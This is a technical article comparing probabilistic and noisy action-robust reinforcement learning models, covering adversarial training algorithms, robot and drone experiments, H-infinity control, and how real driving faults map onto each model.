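$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{b}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\Big].$$

The agent's and adversary's choices enter the same $Q$ and cannot be separated as in the PR-MDP, which makes policy iteration harder. The agent's step is unchanged, but updating the adversary requires more than finding the lowest action value in each state.

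The one-state example shows why a plain minimum fails. If the adversary starts at $b=-1$, the agent's best reply is $a=-1$, which earns 1. The adversary's most harmful response is then $b=1$, and the agent's best reply to that is $a=1$, which also earns 1. The adversary then returns to $b=-1$, and the cycle repeats forever. The correct update is to choose the $b$ that minimizes the reward from the agent's *best reply*. That reward is $(0.9+0.1|b|)^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$, so the procedure finds the value of 0.81 after one round.

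In general, the solution of this small game is a random mixture of actions for each side. If a developer restricts both sides to 21 steering positions, the game in each state is a 21-by-21 table of outcomes, and a linear program can find the best mixtures. With 21 throttle levels as well, the table grows to 441 by 441. The same update in a PR-MDP only requires finding the smallest of 441 numbers.

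The convergence guarantee still holds if the developer solves every small game exactly. Tessler and colleagues show that the largest error shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size in each round. Their proof for general two-player games also covers the soft update, with the same factor and under the same assumptions as in the PR-MDP. The values again approach the robust optimum from above.

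The gradient shortcut from the PR-MDP does not work here because it leads to the plain minimum, which is the wrong update for this model. Tessler and colleagues still base their neural-network training on the soft update in both models, but they call it a heuristic in the noisy case.

In the one-state example, gradient training of two fixed commands can get stuck at $a=1$ and $b=-1$, where the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. A slightly larger $a$ would raise the reward and a slightly smaller $b$ would lower it, but both are already at their limits. A coin toss would guarantee a reward of 0.81.

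Gradient training can also get stuck for reasons other than limits on the range of actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang et al., 2020) analyses a toy game (not itself an NR-MDP) in which the agent chooses $\theta$, the adversary chooses $\omega$, and the agent receives $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$. At the equilibrium, both choose zero and the reward is zero. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$, where the reward is −0.25, the worst the agent could do against that $\omega$. The paper proves that gradient training ends up on this curve whenever it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5.

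They address this by adding random noise to each training update (Langevin dynamics), so that training samples from a distribution over policies instead of searching for a single best one. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* adds the same kind of noise in its NR-MDP training for drones. Kamalaruban and colleagues present the method as a more stable way to train, not as a better definition of the solution. Their procedure still returns one deterministic policy, so it can escape bad stopping points but does not produce the randomized policy that the one-state example requires.

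Some control problems can be solved without a small game. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues study continuous-time systems in which the action enters linearly, as a force or torque does. The agent receives a convex penalty for its command, and the adversary adds a disturbance to that command. Over a very short interval, their contributions to the value add up, so each side can optimise on its own without randomising. The agent pushes in the direction that raises the value, and the adversary pushes in the direction that lowers it fastest. If only the disturbance's amplitude is limited, the adversary always pushes at full strength in one direction or the other. The NR-MDP lacks this separation because it calculates the reward from the executed action, which combines both choices.

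### The two models over one step

Over a single step, the effects of the two models are easy to compare. Suppose that the same $Q$ applies in both, and that the agent and adversary pick $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\text{PR: } (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,b), \qquad \text{NR: } Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big).$$

The PR-MDP averages the values of two actions, while the NR-MDP takes the value of the average action. The two results are equal if $Q$ is linear in the action. The PR value is lower where $Q$ is concave and higher where it is convex. The table gives the best guarantee the agent can get at $\alpha = 0.1$ for three simple rewards, where $u$ is the executed action.

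| Reward | PR-MDP | NR-MDP, fixed command | NR-MDP, random command |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $-u^2$ | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| $u^2$ | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The reward $-u^2$ is a typical tracking cost that penalises any departure from the correct action, here zero. Suppose the agent commands zero and $\alpha=0.1$. In the PR-MDP, the adversary takes over one time in ten and causes the full loss of 1. In the NR-MDP, it can move the action only as far as 0.1 or −0.1, for a loss of 0.01. The expected losses are $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ respectively, so their ratio grows as the disturbance weakens. At $\alpha=0.01$, the PR loss is a hundred times the NR loss.

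With the reward $u^2$, the noisy model is harsher because the NR adversary weakens every command. The PR adversary can block the agent's extreme command only one time in ten, which leaves an expected reward of 0.9.

In driving, action values rarely curve the same way across the whole range of actions. Suppose that any executed action within 0.3 of straight ahead is harmless and anything beyond it puts the car in a ditch, for a loss of 100. In the PR-MDP, the expected loss is 10 whichever safe command the agent picks, because a replacement ignores the command. In the NR-MDP, commands up to about 0.22 incur no loss, because even the worst noise keeps the executed action within 0.3, but a command of 0.25 can be executed as 0.325 and incur the full loss of 100. An agent preparing for noise therefore has reason to keep only a small margin in its commands. That margin doesn't help against replacement,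 so an agent preparing for replacement has to avoid such states.

Over a whole journey, the two models are harder to compare because they no longer share the same $Q$. $Q$ includes the value of later states, which depends on future disturbances.

### A car between walls

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Full steering moves a car 0.5 m sideways in one step, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $y$ is the car's sideways position, its position one step later is

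$$y' = y + 0.45\,a + 0.05\,b.$$

Suppose there is a wall on the right and open space on the left. The adversary's worst attack is to push right on every step, which moves the car 5 cm each time. The agent can cancel this with a constant correction of 0.05/0.45, or 0.111, to the left. If the adversary stops pushing, the car drifts 5 cm per step into the open space, which is harmless.

With walls on both sides, no fixed correction works. If the agent always steers 0.111 to the left, the adversary switches to pushing left too, and the car approaches the left wall at 10 cm per step. If the agent always steers straight ahead, the car drifts 5 cm per step towards whichever wall the adversary chooses and is a metre off course after 20 steps.

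The agent has to respond to where the car is. If it corrects the full measured offset at each step, using $a=-y/0.45$, only the newest push remains and the car stays within 5 cm of the centre. If it corrects half the offset per step, the car can stray up to 10 cm. The limit is also 10 cm if the measurement arrives one step late, even if the agent accounts for its own last command, because two pushes can accumulate before it can respond.

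In the PR-MDP, a single replacement moves the car the full 50 cm. If the walls leave 40 cm on each side, the first replacement ends the drive, on average after ten steps, and no feedback rule can prevent it. The average push is the same in both models, since a tenth of 50 cm is 5 cm. Position is linear in the action, which is the case where the models agree. They differ in how much of the push arrives before the agent can correct it.

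In the NR-MDP, the agent's reduced authority limits what feedback can correct. Suppose a bend requires 0.85 of full steering. The agent commands full lock, the adversary opposes it, and the wheels reach only 0.8. The car runs wide by 2.5 cm per step, or half a metre over 20 steps. The agent cannot steer any harder, so it has to slow down before the bend. Under additive noise of the same size, the wheels would reach at least 0.9 and the car could take the bend at its original speed.

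### Extra weight as an opposing force

Tessler and colleagues compare extra weight to an opposing force, an analogy they take from an older control theory. For example, a 1,500 kg car carrying 300 kg of passengers and luggage on a level road with no drag accelerates at only 1,500/1,800, or 83 per cent, of the rate it would reach empty with the same throttle. The empty car would accelerate at the same reduced rate if an opposing force cancelled 17 per cent of its driving force.

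An NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ can reproduce this exactly if the adversary plays $b=-0.67a$, which turns a command $a$ into $0.83a$. At full throttle the worst executed action is 0.8, so the model covers up to 25 per cent of extra weight, or 375 kg. It covers lighter cars less well. A car that is 10 per cent lighter than expected accelerates as if the command were $1.11a$, and the adversary can match that only for commands up to about 0.47. At full throttle the light car accelerates as if the command were 1.11, but a blend of two commands cannot exceed 1.

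Lutter and colleagues tested robustness to changes in mass by attaching extra weights to a physical cart that balances a pole and to a physical rotating pendulum. Policies trained against an adversary were more robust than those from standard deep reinforcement learning or the same method without an adversary. Their framework covers disturbances to states, observations and model parameters as well as actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of disturbed actions.

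The older theory is *H-infinity control*, which designs a controller for the worst disturbance. In the formulation that Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, use for drones, the designer looks for a controller whose output error is never more than $\eta$ times the size of the disturbance that caused it. For a disturbance $w_k$ and an error $y_k$ at each step $k$, this requires

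$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(y_k^2-\eta^2 w_k^2\big)\Big]\le 0\quad\text{for every possible disturbance.}$$

Like the NR-MDP, H-infinity control sets a controller against an adversary. The NR-MDP caps the adversary's disturbance at each step but doesn't penalize it, while H-infinity control sets no cap and instead penalizes the adversary by $\eta^2w^2$ for each disturbance $w$.

A single step shows how this changes the adversary's behaviour. If the car is off course by $x$ and a push adds $w$, the adversary maximises $(x+w)^2-\eta^2w^2$ by choosing $w=x/(\eta^2-1)$. With $\eta=3$, it pushes by an eighth of the existing error. When the car is exactly on course, the adversary doesn't push at all. An adversary whose pushes are capped but not penalised pushes at full strength even then, since it gains from any error. If $\eta$ is 1 or less, the penalty is too small to deter the adversary and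 the damage is unlimited, so a designer can't demand an arbitrarily small $\eta$.

The charge also removes the need for randomness in this example. Without it, the adversary's objective is convex in $w$, so the best pushes lie at both ends of the range and the adversary gains by choosing between them unpredictably. With $\eta$ above 1, the objective is concave and has one best push. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the contest has an equilibrium in fixed control rules, which engineers can compute from a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic $H_\infty$ control problem with unknown dynamics*, solve a stochastic version of this problem from recorded data without a model of the system. They prove that if the error in each iteration stays within a certain range, the result ends up close to the equilibrium.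 For nonlinear systems, Lee and Lee describe the corresponding equation as extremely difficult to solve directly, so they train neural networks instead and adjust $\eta$ during training.

The two guarantees also differ for disturbances larger than expected. If the error starts at zero, an H-infinity controller that meets its bound keeps the error at most proportional to the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance doubles the bound on the error. A policy that is optimal in the NR-MDP has a guaranteed worst-case score only for disturbances up to $\alpha$.

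The NR-MDP covers only disturbances that a change of action can imitate. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that this also excludes changes in lighting, such as glare on a camera. Even a disturbance that it covers may require a very large $\alpha$. On ice where steering has no effect, the executed action is zero whatever the command, and the adversary can cancel a full-lock command only if $\alpha$ is at least one half. Lutter and colleagues warn that covering every kind of error with one powerful adversary would make the policy too conservative. With $\alpha$ at one half, the agent would have to drive as if its steering might fail completely at every step, on dry roads as well as on ice.

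## Training neural policies under each model

A car's position and speed are continuous, so a table can't list every state. Developers use neural networks instead, and they replace the exact best responses of policy iteration with many small gradient steps. Tessler and colleagues started from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains two networks. The *actor* takes a state and outputs one action. The *critic* takes a state and an action and estimates $Q$. DDPG calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor's weights to shift the action in the direction that raises the estimate.

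Action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) adds a third network, the adversary. Like the actor, it outputs one action for each state, but training adjusts its weights to lower the critic's estimate.

### One round of training

AR-DDPG repeats the following steps:

1. Form the action. In the PR version, the robot executes the actor's output with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's otherwise. In the NR version, it executes the blend of the two.
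2. Add some exploration noise, execute the result, and store the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. Draw a random batch from the buffer and update the actor, then the critic. Do this $N$ times.
4. Draw another batch and update the adversary once.
5. Move the *target networks*, which are slow-moving copies of all three networks, a little towards the current ones.

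The target networks supply the values that the critic learns to predict. With $\mu$ for the actor and $\bar\mu$ for the adversary, these are

$$\text{PR: } r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big],$$
$$\text{NR: } r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',(1-\alpha)\mu(s')+\alpha\bar\mu(s')\big).$$

The PR target is the κ-operator of Klima and colleagues, with the two networks' outputs replacing the exact best and worst actions. If $\alpha$ is zero, both targets reduce to the ordinary DDPG target. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* derives its non-robust version for drones by setting $\alpha$ to zero.

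The $N$ actor updates roughly approximate the complete best response in policy iteration, since nobody can tell exactly when a neural network has finished learning.

### Where each gradient is taken

Let $J$ be the average value over the states that the actor and adversary visit together, and let $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ be the weights of their networks. Tessler and colleagues prove that the two gradients are

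$$\nabla_\theta J=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu(s)\,\nabla_u Q(s,u)\big],\qquad \nabla_{\bar\theta} J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\bar\theta}\bar\mu(s)\,\nabla_u Q(s,u)\big].$$

Both models use the same formulas but define the action $u$ differently. In the PR-MDP, $u$ is the actor's output in the first formula and the adversary's output in the second. In the NR-MDP, $u$ is the blended action in both formulas.

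The weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ arise for different reasons in the two models. In the PR-MDP, the actor's output reaches the robot in only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of steps. In the NR-MDP, it always reaches the robot, but changing it by 1 changes the executed action by only $1-\alpha$. In both models the weight is a constant, and Tessler and colleagues compare it to a change in learning rate. According to Kamalaruban and colleagues, they trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. This almost cancels a constant factor, so the weight matters even less in practice.

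The choice of $u$ matters much more. Suppose the best executed steering in some state is 0.3, $Q(s,u)=-(u-0.3)^2$, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the adversary outputs −1. In the PR version, an actor that outputs 0.3 has zero gradient and stays there, so the adversary's −1 does not affect the actor's choice in this state.

In the NR version, the same output of 0.3 produces a blend of $0.9\times0.3-0.1=0.17$. The slope of $Q$ at 0.17 is 0.26, so the actor's gradient is about 0.23, and its output rises until it reaches 0.44, where the blend is 0.3.

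But as soon as the actor overshoots slightly, the adversary's gradient changes sign and its output moves towards +1, against which the actor's best output is only 0.22. At equilibrium, the actor outputs 0.33 and the adversary outputs −1 or +1 at random. AR-DDPG can't represent that adversary, because its network always gives the same output in the same state. A deterministic adversary can therefore be a problem even in ordinary steering, where the actor doesn't need to randomise.

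### The 2019 robot experiments

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. They also compared no exploration noise with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise, which drifts slowly and so pushes consecutive actions in the same direction, and with parameter noise, which perturbs the networks' weights instead of their outputs.

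Each configuration was trained with five random seeds, and each final policy was run for 100 episodes. These tests had no adversary, but the robot's mass was set to values not used in training. The baseline was the best ordinary version of DDPG found, which used parameter noise.

For the PR version, performance peaked at an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. Tessler and colleagues settled on $\alpha=0.1$, ten actor updates per adversary update, and parameter noise. Some runs with OU noise scored higher, but parameter noise was more stable and so more likely to work on other robots.

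The NR version often did about as well, but small changes in the settings could radically alter its performance, with no clear pattern. The chosen configuration used $\alpha=0.1$, OU noise and one actor update per adversary update, a ratio not in the list of tested values. The adversary's swings in the steering example may be one cause of this instability, but the experiments don't isolate their effect.

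Next they applied the chosen settings to other MuJoCo robots without retuning. One test replaced the robot's action with a random one with some probability, and another changed the robot's mass. On most robots, both the PR and NR versions beat the baseline under disturbance and, more surprisingly, without any disturbance. PR did better than NR on Hopper, but not on every robot.

Random replacement is a mild form of the PR disturbance, and a change in mass is the standard example for the NR model. Neither test uses an adversary that searches for the policy's weaknesses. The results therefore show that the policies generalise well, but they don't measure reward in the worst case, which is the concern of both models.

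On InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the PR version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, and that an adversary with too much control may prevent the agent from ever learning to balance the pole. The second problem resembles that of the car between two close walls, where a single replaced action ends the drive whatever the policy does. An agent in that position learns little from its failures because it could not have avoided them.

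### Training without the adversary's interference

During training, an adversary changes both the values that the critic learns and the experience that the robot collects. To separate these effects, Tessler and colleagues let the actor alone control the robot during data collection but kept the robust updates. Training this way would also be convenient, since the robot would perform fewer harmful actions.

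The NR version kept most of its gain, and the adversary's interference added only a little stability. The PR version lost its gain because it needed both the robust updates and experience in which the adversary took control.

They describe the PR result as surprising, but the size of the disturbance probably explains it. At $\alpha=0.1$, the blended action in the NR version differs from the actor's output by at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary exploration noise covers much of that range, so the critic's training data already includes similar actions. In the PR version, the adversary's action can lie anywhere on the scale. If only the actor drives, the critic must estimate the value of actions that hardly appear in its data, and of the states they lead to. Klima and colleagues' learners avoided this problem by exploring at random in a small grid.

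For a driving policy, this suggests that the simulator should occasionally execute a violent swerve during PR training, because a critic trained only on recordings of smooth driving would not learn what happens after one.

### Why robust training might help an undisturbed robot

Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness works as implicit *regularisation*. In machine learning, regularisation means any constraint that discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. The NR-MDP does contain something of the kind. For a single action between −1 and 1 and a small $\alpha$,

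$$\min_b Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\approx Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a\big)-\alpha\left|\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\right|.$$

The last term penalises the actor for choosing an action where $Q$ is steep. At the top of a peak the slope is zero, so the penalty depends on how sharply the peak curves. A critic trained on limited data tends to contain narrow peaks that are absent from the true value function, and an actor trained without the penalty will climb them. The penalty favours broad plateaus, where a small push in the worst direction lowers $Q$ less.

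The PR-MDP imposes no such penalty at the current step, so its gain on an undisturbed robot may come more from exploration. On Hopper, the PR version beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, and Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adversary alone provided enough variety. Both explanations fit the ablation, in which removing the adversary from data collection eliminated the PR gain but not the NR gain.

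### Where practice departs from the proofs

The convergence proof for the soft update applies to the PR-MDP and assumes exact values. AR-DDPG estimates values with neural networks, so Tessler and colleagues call it a heuristic in both versions. The NR version also searches only among deterministic actors, although the best policy may be stochastic.

Tessler and colleagues tested a prediction of the theory by reversing the usual training ratio, in which the actor gets several updates for each adversary update. The reversal should make no difference in the PR-MDP, where the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter, and should hurt performance in the NR-MDP. Contrary to the PR-MDP prediction, the stronger adversary made performance worse. One possible reason they offer is that the actor received fewer updates for the same total number of steps, which would be an artefact of the experiment.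 Another is that an adversary that learns quickly may push the actor into a poor solution early on. That would be a real weakness of the method, and much of the later work tries to fix similar problems.

### The probabilistic version on a drone

Deshpande, Minai and Kumar, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*, applied the PR version of AR-DDPG to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a fixed point and hover there. The policy received 18 numbers describing the quadcopter's orientation and its errors in position, velocity and rotation rate, and output a thrust for each motor. They used $\alpha=0.1$, 20 actor updates per adversary update, and OU noise for exploration. Training took about two hours on a desktop computer.

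With a time step of 0.01 seconds, this $\alpha$ gives about ten replacements per second, each lasting one step. A replacement that short can barely move a 1.5 kg drone, so the disturbance resembles constant vibration more than the occasional shove that the PR-MDP is supposed to represent.

Tests of the finished policy combined 11 masses, from half to twice the training value, with 11 probabilities of disturbance, from 0 to 0.5. When a disturbance occurred, the simulator added a random number between −1 and 1 to each motor's command. This differs from the PR-MDP, where the disturbance replaces the policy's command, and from the NR-MDP, where it perturbs every command.

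A drone with twice the mass needs about 3.7 newtons more thrust from each motor to stay in the air. If the conversion from network output to thrust stays as it was in training, every output has to shift by a constant amount of about 0.5, which is more persistent than anything the training included.

The robust policy earned more reward than ordinary DDPG both without disturbance and when the mass or actions differed from training, although its performance fell as the disturbances grew. Deshpande and colleagues present these results as colour maps based on ten episodes per combination, which are better evidence for the overall pattern than for differences between individual cells. They suggest combining robust training with *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as mass during training.

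### A noisier optimiser for the noisy game

Kamalaruban and colleagues kept the NR-MDP, with $\alpha=0.1$ as in the 2019 experiments, and changed how the networks learn. In each round of their Langevin method, the actor and the adversary take several noisy gradient steps. The method keeps a running average of the weights and starts the next round from a mixture of that average and the weights from the start of the current round.

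The noise is meant to free training from false stopping points, which more information about the shape of the objective wouldn't necessarily do. In their toy game, where the reward depends only on the product $\theta\omega$, they prove that a method with perfect knowledge of each player's curvature never changes that product. A large network has many directions in which false stopping points may exist, and they argue that the chance of avoiding them all shrinks exponentially with the number of directions. They expect the noise to be a slight disadvantage where there are few such points.

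They report that the noisy method consistently beat existing ones on several MuJoCo robots when test conditions differed from training. They also say that ordinary optimisation had failed on the inverted pendulum but that the noisy method copes with it. However, the failure that Tessler and colleagues describe concerned the PR version, so success in the NR-MDP doesn't show that the original problem is solved.

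In another experiment, they used the noisy method to train a policy on the ordinary objective, with no adversary. It matched or beat policies trained on the robust objective with conventional optimisation. A better search through the space of policies may therefore provide some of the benefit that people attribute to adversaries.

### Replacing the adversary network with a second critic

Nie and colleagues use no adversary network, and they train against additive errors of at most $\epsilon$ instead of the NR blend. One critic estimates ordinary values, and a second estimates values assuming the worst error will occur at every later step. To find that error, the method starts from the actor's output and takes several gradient descent steps on the second critic, staying within $\epsilon$.

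The actor then maximises a weighted sum of the two critics' estimates, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on ordinary performance. When the gradients from the two critics conflict, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other, a technique called gradient surgery.

They built this into two common algorithms, PPO, which trains stochastic policies, and TD3, a successor to DDPG. They trained at strengths between 0.1 and 0.3 with at least ten seeds, and tested under no disturbance, random errors, random errors of maximum size, and errors chosen to minimise the ordinary or the robust critic's estimate. Each cell of the table shows the average reward for a TD3 version, first without disturbance and then under errors that minimise the ordinary critic's estimate. For "NR/PR", Nie and colleagues trained with both of the 2019 models and reported the higher score in each case.

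| Robot | TD3 | NR/PR | Robust TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 3,435 | 705 / 184 | 6,228 / 4,928 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 1,938 | 2,616 / 2,389 | 4,725 / 4,006 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 1,110 | 2,865 / 2,381 | 3,618 / 2,554 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 5,984 | 1,461 / 1,323 | 12,088 / 7,786 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the 2019 methods work roughly as intended. They earn somewhat less reward than ordinary TD3 without an attack, but more under attack. On HalfCheetah, the attack reduces their reward by only 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for TD3, but TD3 under attack still earns more than four times as much. Percentage loss is therefore a poor measure of action robustness, because a policy can lose little simply by earning little to begin with, and such a policy is no use for driving.

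These numbers contradict the claim that training under the two models improves undisturbed performance. On Ant, neither model scored above 705, about an eighth of what ordinary TD3 earned. The comparison calls for caution because the developers of a competing method ran it, and the 2019 settings were sensitive to tuning. The baselines also differ. TD3 already adds small random errors to the action when it calculates the critic's targets, which smooths the critic's estimates much as regularisation would, so a robust method has less to gain over TD3 than over DDPG.

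Training with random action noise can also improve undisturbed performance, though not reliably. When Nie and colleagues trained ordinary TD3 with random errors in its actions, the undisturbed reward rose from 9,745 to 11,167 on HalfCheetah but fell slightly on the other three robots.

Without gradient surgery, the robust version's reward on Hopper under attack fell from 2,554 to 1,025, below that of ordinary TD3. The differences between methods are less impressive against the strongest attack. On Walker2d, the robust version scored 1,172 (standard error 317) and the 2019 methods scored 1,070 (standard error 229).

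### Limiting the adversary

Several methods from 2026 deal with an adversary that overwhelms the agent, but they don't train on either of the 2019 models. *Taming the Adversary* argues that action-robust models limit the adversary by construction but suit uncertain actions better than persistent changes in the dynamics. Its own adversary applies an outside force and maximises the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated square of the force. Making the force 10 per cent stronger raises its square by 21 per cent, so the ratio increases only if the agent's cost rises by more than that.

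In tests on a cart with a double pendulum, this method had the lowest cost at every force level, including one outside the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. Its advantage was smaller on the single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode. The method seems to help most where an unrestrained adversary does the most harm to training.

The strength of the disturbance can also vary with the situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that attacks of a fixed size are too destructive in some states and too weak in others. Its method estimates how critical each state is and limits the attack so that the task remains solvable. Policies trained this way coped with a wider range of disturbances than policies trained with a fixed or randomly chosen attack size, without losing performance when undisturbed. Tessler and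 colleagues had mentioned the possibility of varying $\alpha$ by state but tested only constant values. A car closely passing a parked lorry might need a smaller $\alpha$ during training than one on an empty road, because it may otherwise never learn to pass.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test than the 2019 experiments. After training, it freezes the policy and trains a new adversary against it, on four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. A test without such an adversary can miss large losses in reward. Nie and colleagues found that on Ant, random errors reduced ordinary TD3's reward by about 2 per cent, while the strongest deliberate errors within the same limit reduced it by 87 per cent.

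## Which driving faults fit which model

Both models assume that the policy receives the true state and that something then alters its command. Few faults in a real car match either model exactly. How well a model fits depends on where the fault occurs between sensing and motion and how long it lasts.

A braking defect in several electric cars is close to the PR-MDP, because the driver asks for one action and the car executes another. According to Jalopnik's *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs*, General Motors found that the software could misread the wheels' movement, and the car temporarily lose braking, if the driver briefly released and reapplied the brakes over a bump in a slow, sharp turn. GM knew of 20 minor accidents. Jalopnik's *Acura ZDX Recalled For Temporary Loss Of Braking Like Its GM Brethren* quotes the recall report for a related Honda model, which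 explains that the software wrongly detects deep wheel slip and commands less brake pressure. Pressing the pedal again restores the brakes.

The NR-MDP is a good match for a steering offset, such as a wheel that always points slightly to the left of the commanded angle, because the adversary can reproduce the offset by shifting the action by the same small amount at every step.

The table compares ten kinds of fault with the two models.

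| Fault | Where it enters | Closest model | Main problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted command | Between policy and actuator | PR-MDP | The connection may stay down |
| Brake or steering failure | Actuator | PR-MDP, for the onset | The failure usually lasts |
| Tyre burst | Tyres | PR-MDP for the jolt, NR-MDP for the pull | Neither model covers both phases |
| Gust | Force on the car body | PR-MDP if very short, otherwise NR-MDP | Steering can only roughly imitate it |
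| Steering offset | Actuator | NR-MDP | The adversary may also switch sides |
| Actuator lag | Actuator | NR-MDP, for gentle driving | The error depends on earlier commands |
| Extra load | Car's response | NR-MDP | A large load needs a large α |
| Wet road | Tyres | NR-MDP, roughly | Only hard commands fall short |
| Sensor error | Observation | Neither | The car executes the chosen action |
| Sudden obstacle | State | Neither | The car executes the chosen action |

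### Obstacles and sensor errors

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the car still carries out the policy's action, but the state has changed, so staying on course, which was safe a moment ago, now leads to a collision. In a PR-MDP, staying on course remains safe, but a different action replaces the one the policy chose. Both events cause a sudden loss of reward, so replacing the action can seem a reasonable way to model an obstacle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It also groups a pedestrian's appearance with a brake failure, treating both as random events that more data cannot make less likely.

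However, the two events require different skills. The agent has no influence during a replacement and can only prepare by leaving room. When a pedestrian appears, the agent has full control and must brake or steer correctly straight away. PR training may encourage lower speeds and wider gaps, which help in both cases. But it gives the agent no practice at avoiding pedestrians, because the adversary cannot put one on the road.

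A sensor error changes only what the policy sees. Schott and colleagues use one function for how the state changes after an action and another, $O(x\mid s)$, for the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. Altered actions affect the first function, while sensor errors affect the second and make the policy choose $\pi(x)$ instead of $\pi(s)$.

The difference between $\pi(x)$ and $\pi(s)$ could count as an action error, and if it is small enough, an NR adversary could have caused it. Its size depends on how strongly the policy reacts to its input. But the policy can't correct a sensor error the way it can correct an error in the action itself. Suppose a steering offset holds a car 10 cm to the right of the lane centre. This offset appears in the measurements, so a policy with some memory can add a constant correction. If the position sensor instead reads 10 cm too far to the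 left, the car ends up in the same place, but the measured offset is zero and the policy makes no correction.

Sensor errors also tend to last. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that simulates 94 faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (laser ranging) and 26 for radar. The toolkit schedules them in bursts of consecutive faulty frames.

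### Lag, wet roads and burst tyres

A lagging actuator moves only a fraction $1/w$ of the way towards each new command, so the executed action is

$$u_t=\frac1w\,a_t+\Big(1-\frac1w\Big)u_{t-1}.$$

This is an NR blend in which the previous executed action replaces the adversary's action and $\alpha = 1-1/w$. For $w=4$, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.75, well above 0.5, where the adversary can already cancel any command.

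At $\alpha=0.1$, the NR-MDP covers this lag only if each new command is close to the action already under way. When the steering is near straight ahead, the two can differ by at most about 0.13. That may be enough for gentle lane keeping, but a swerve from 0 to 1 would produce only 0.25 at the first step, well below the model's minimum of 0.8. A better solution is to include $u_{t-1}$ in the state. If the lag is known, it becomes an ordinary part of the car's dynamics and needs no adversary.

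A wet road limits hard commands but hardly affects gentle ones. If the tyres can deliver only 80 per cent of the force that full braking requires, braking commands up to 0.8 work normally and anything higher still produces 0.8. An NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ covers this, because its worst case for a full braking command is also 0.8. If the tyres can deliver only half the force, $\alpha$ has to rise to 0.25. In both cases, the model also trains the agent to handle errors in gentle commands that the wet road does not cause.

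Domain randomisation describes such changes more directly. A developer can train a policy on several levels of friction and load, without translating them into disturbed commands. The aim is for the simulated range to cover the real values (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving*).

A burst tyre causes a jolt, then leaves the car pulling to one side with less grip until it stops. The PR-MDP can produce the jolt, but the car handles normally again at the next step, while the NR-MDP can produce the continuing pull but may not allow a disturbance as large as the jolt. The right model for a gust depends on how long it lasts. At ten commands a second, a two-second gust lasts for 20 steps and acts more like a steady push than a single replaced command.

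### Failures that last

The PR-MDP almost never produces long failures, because it draws each replacement independently. At $\alpha=0.1$, the average failure lasts 1.1 steps. At ten commands a second, a one-second failure needs ten replacements in a row, and the probability that such a run begins at a given step is $10^{-10}$. On average, it would take about 35 years of simulated driving to see one.

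A stronger adversary does not solve this problem, because the PR adversary gets control only at random and $\alpha$ limits how much the NR adversary can change the action. A complete, permanent brake failure therefore lasts too long for the PR-MDP to model and is too large for the NR-MDP to model at any moderate $\alpha$.

The average number of replaced commands is a poor measure of danger. Suppose each replaced steering command moves the car half a metre sideways, and ten of the next 100 commands are replaced. If the ten are spread out, the car may be able to recover after each one, but if they come in a row and all push the same way, the car moves five metres, more than the width of a lane.

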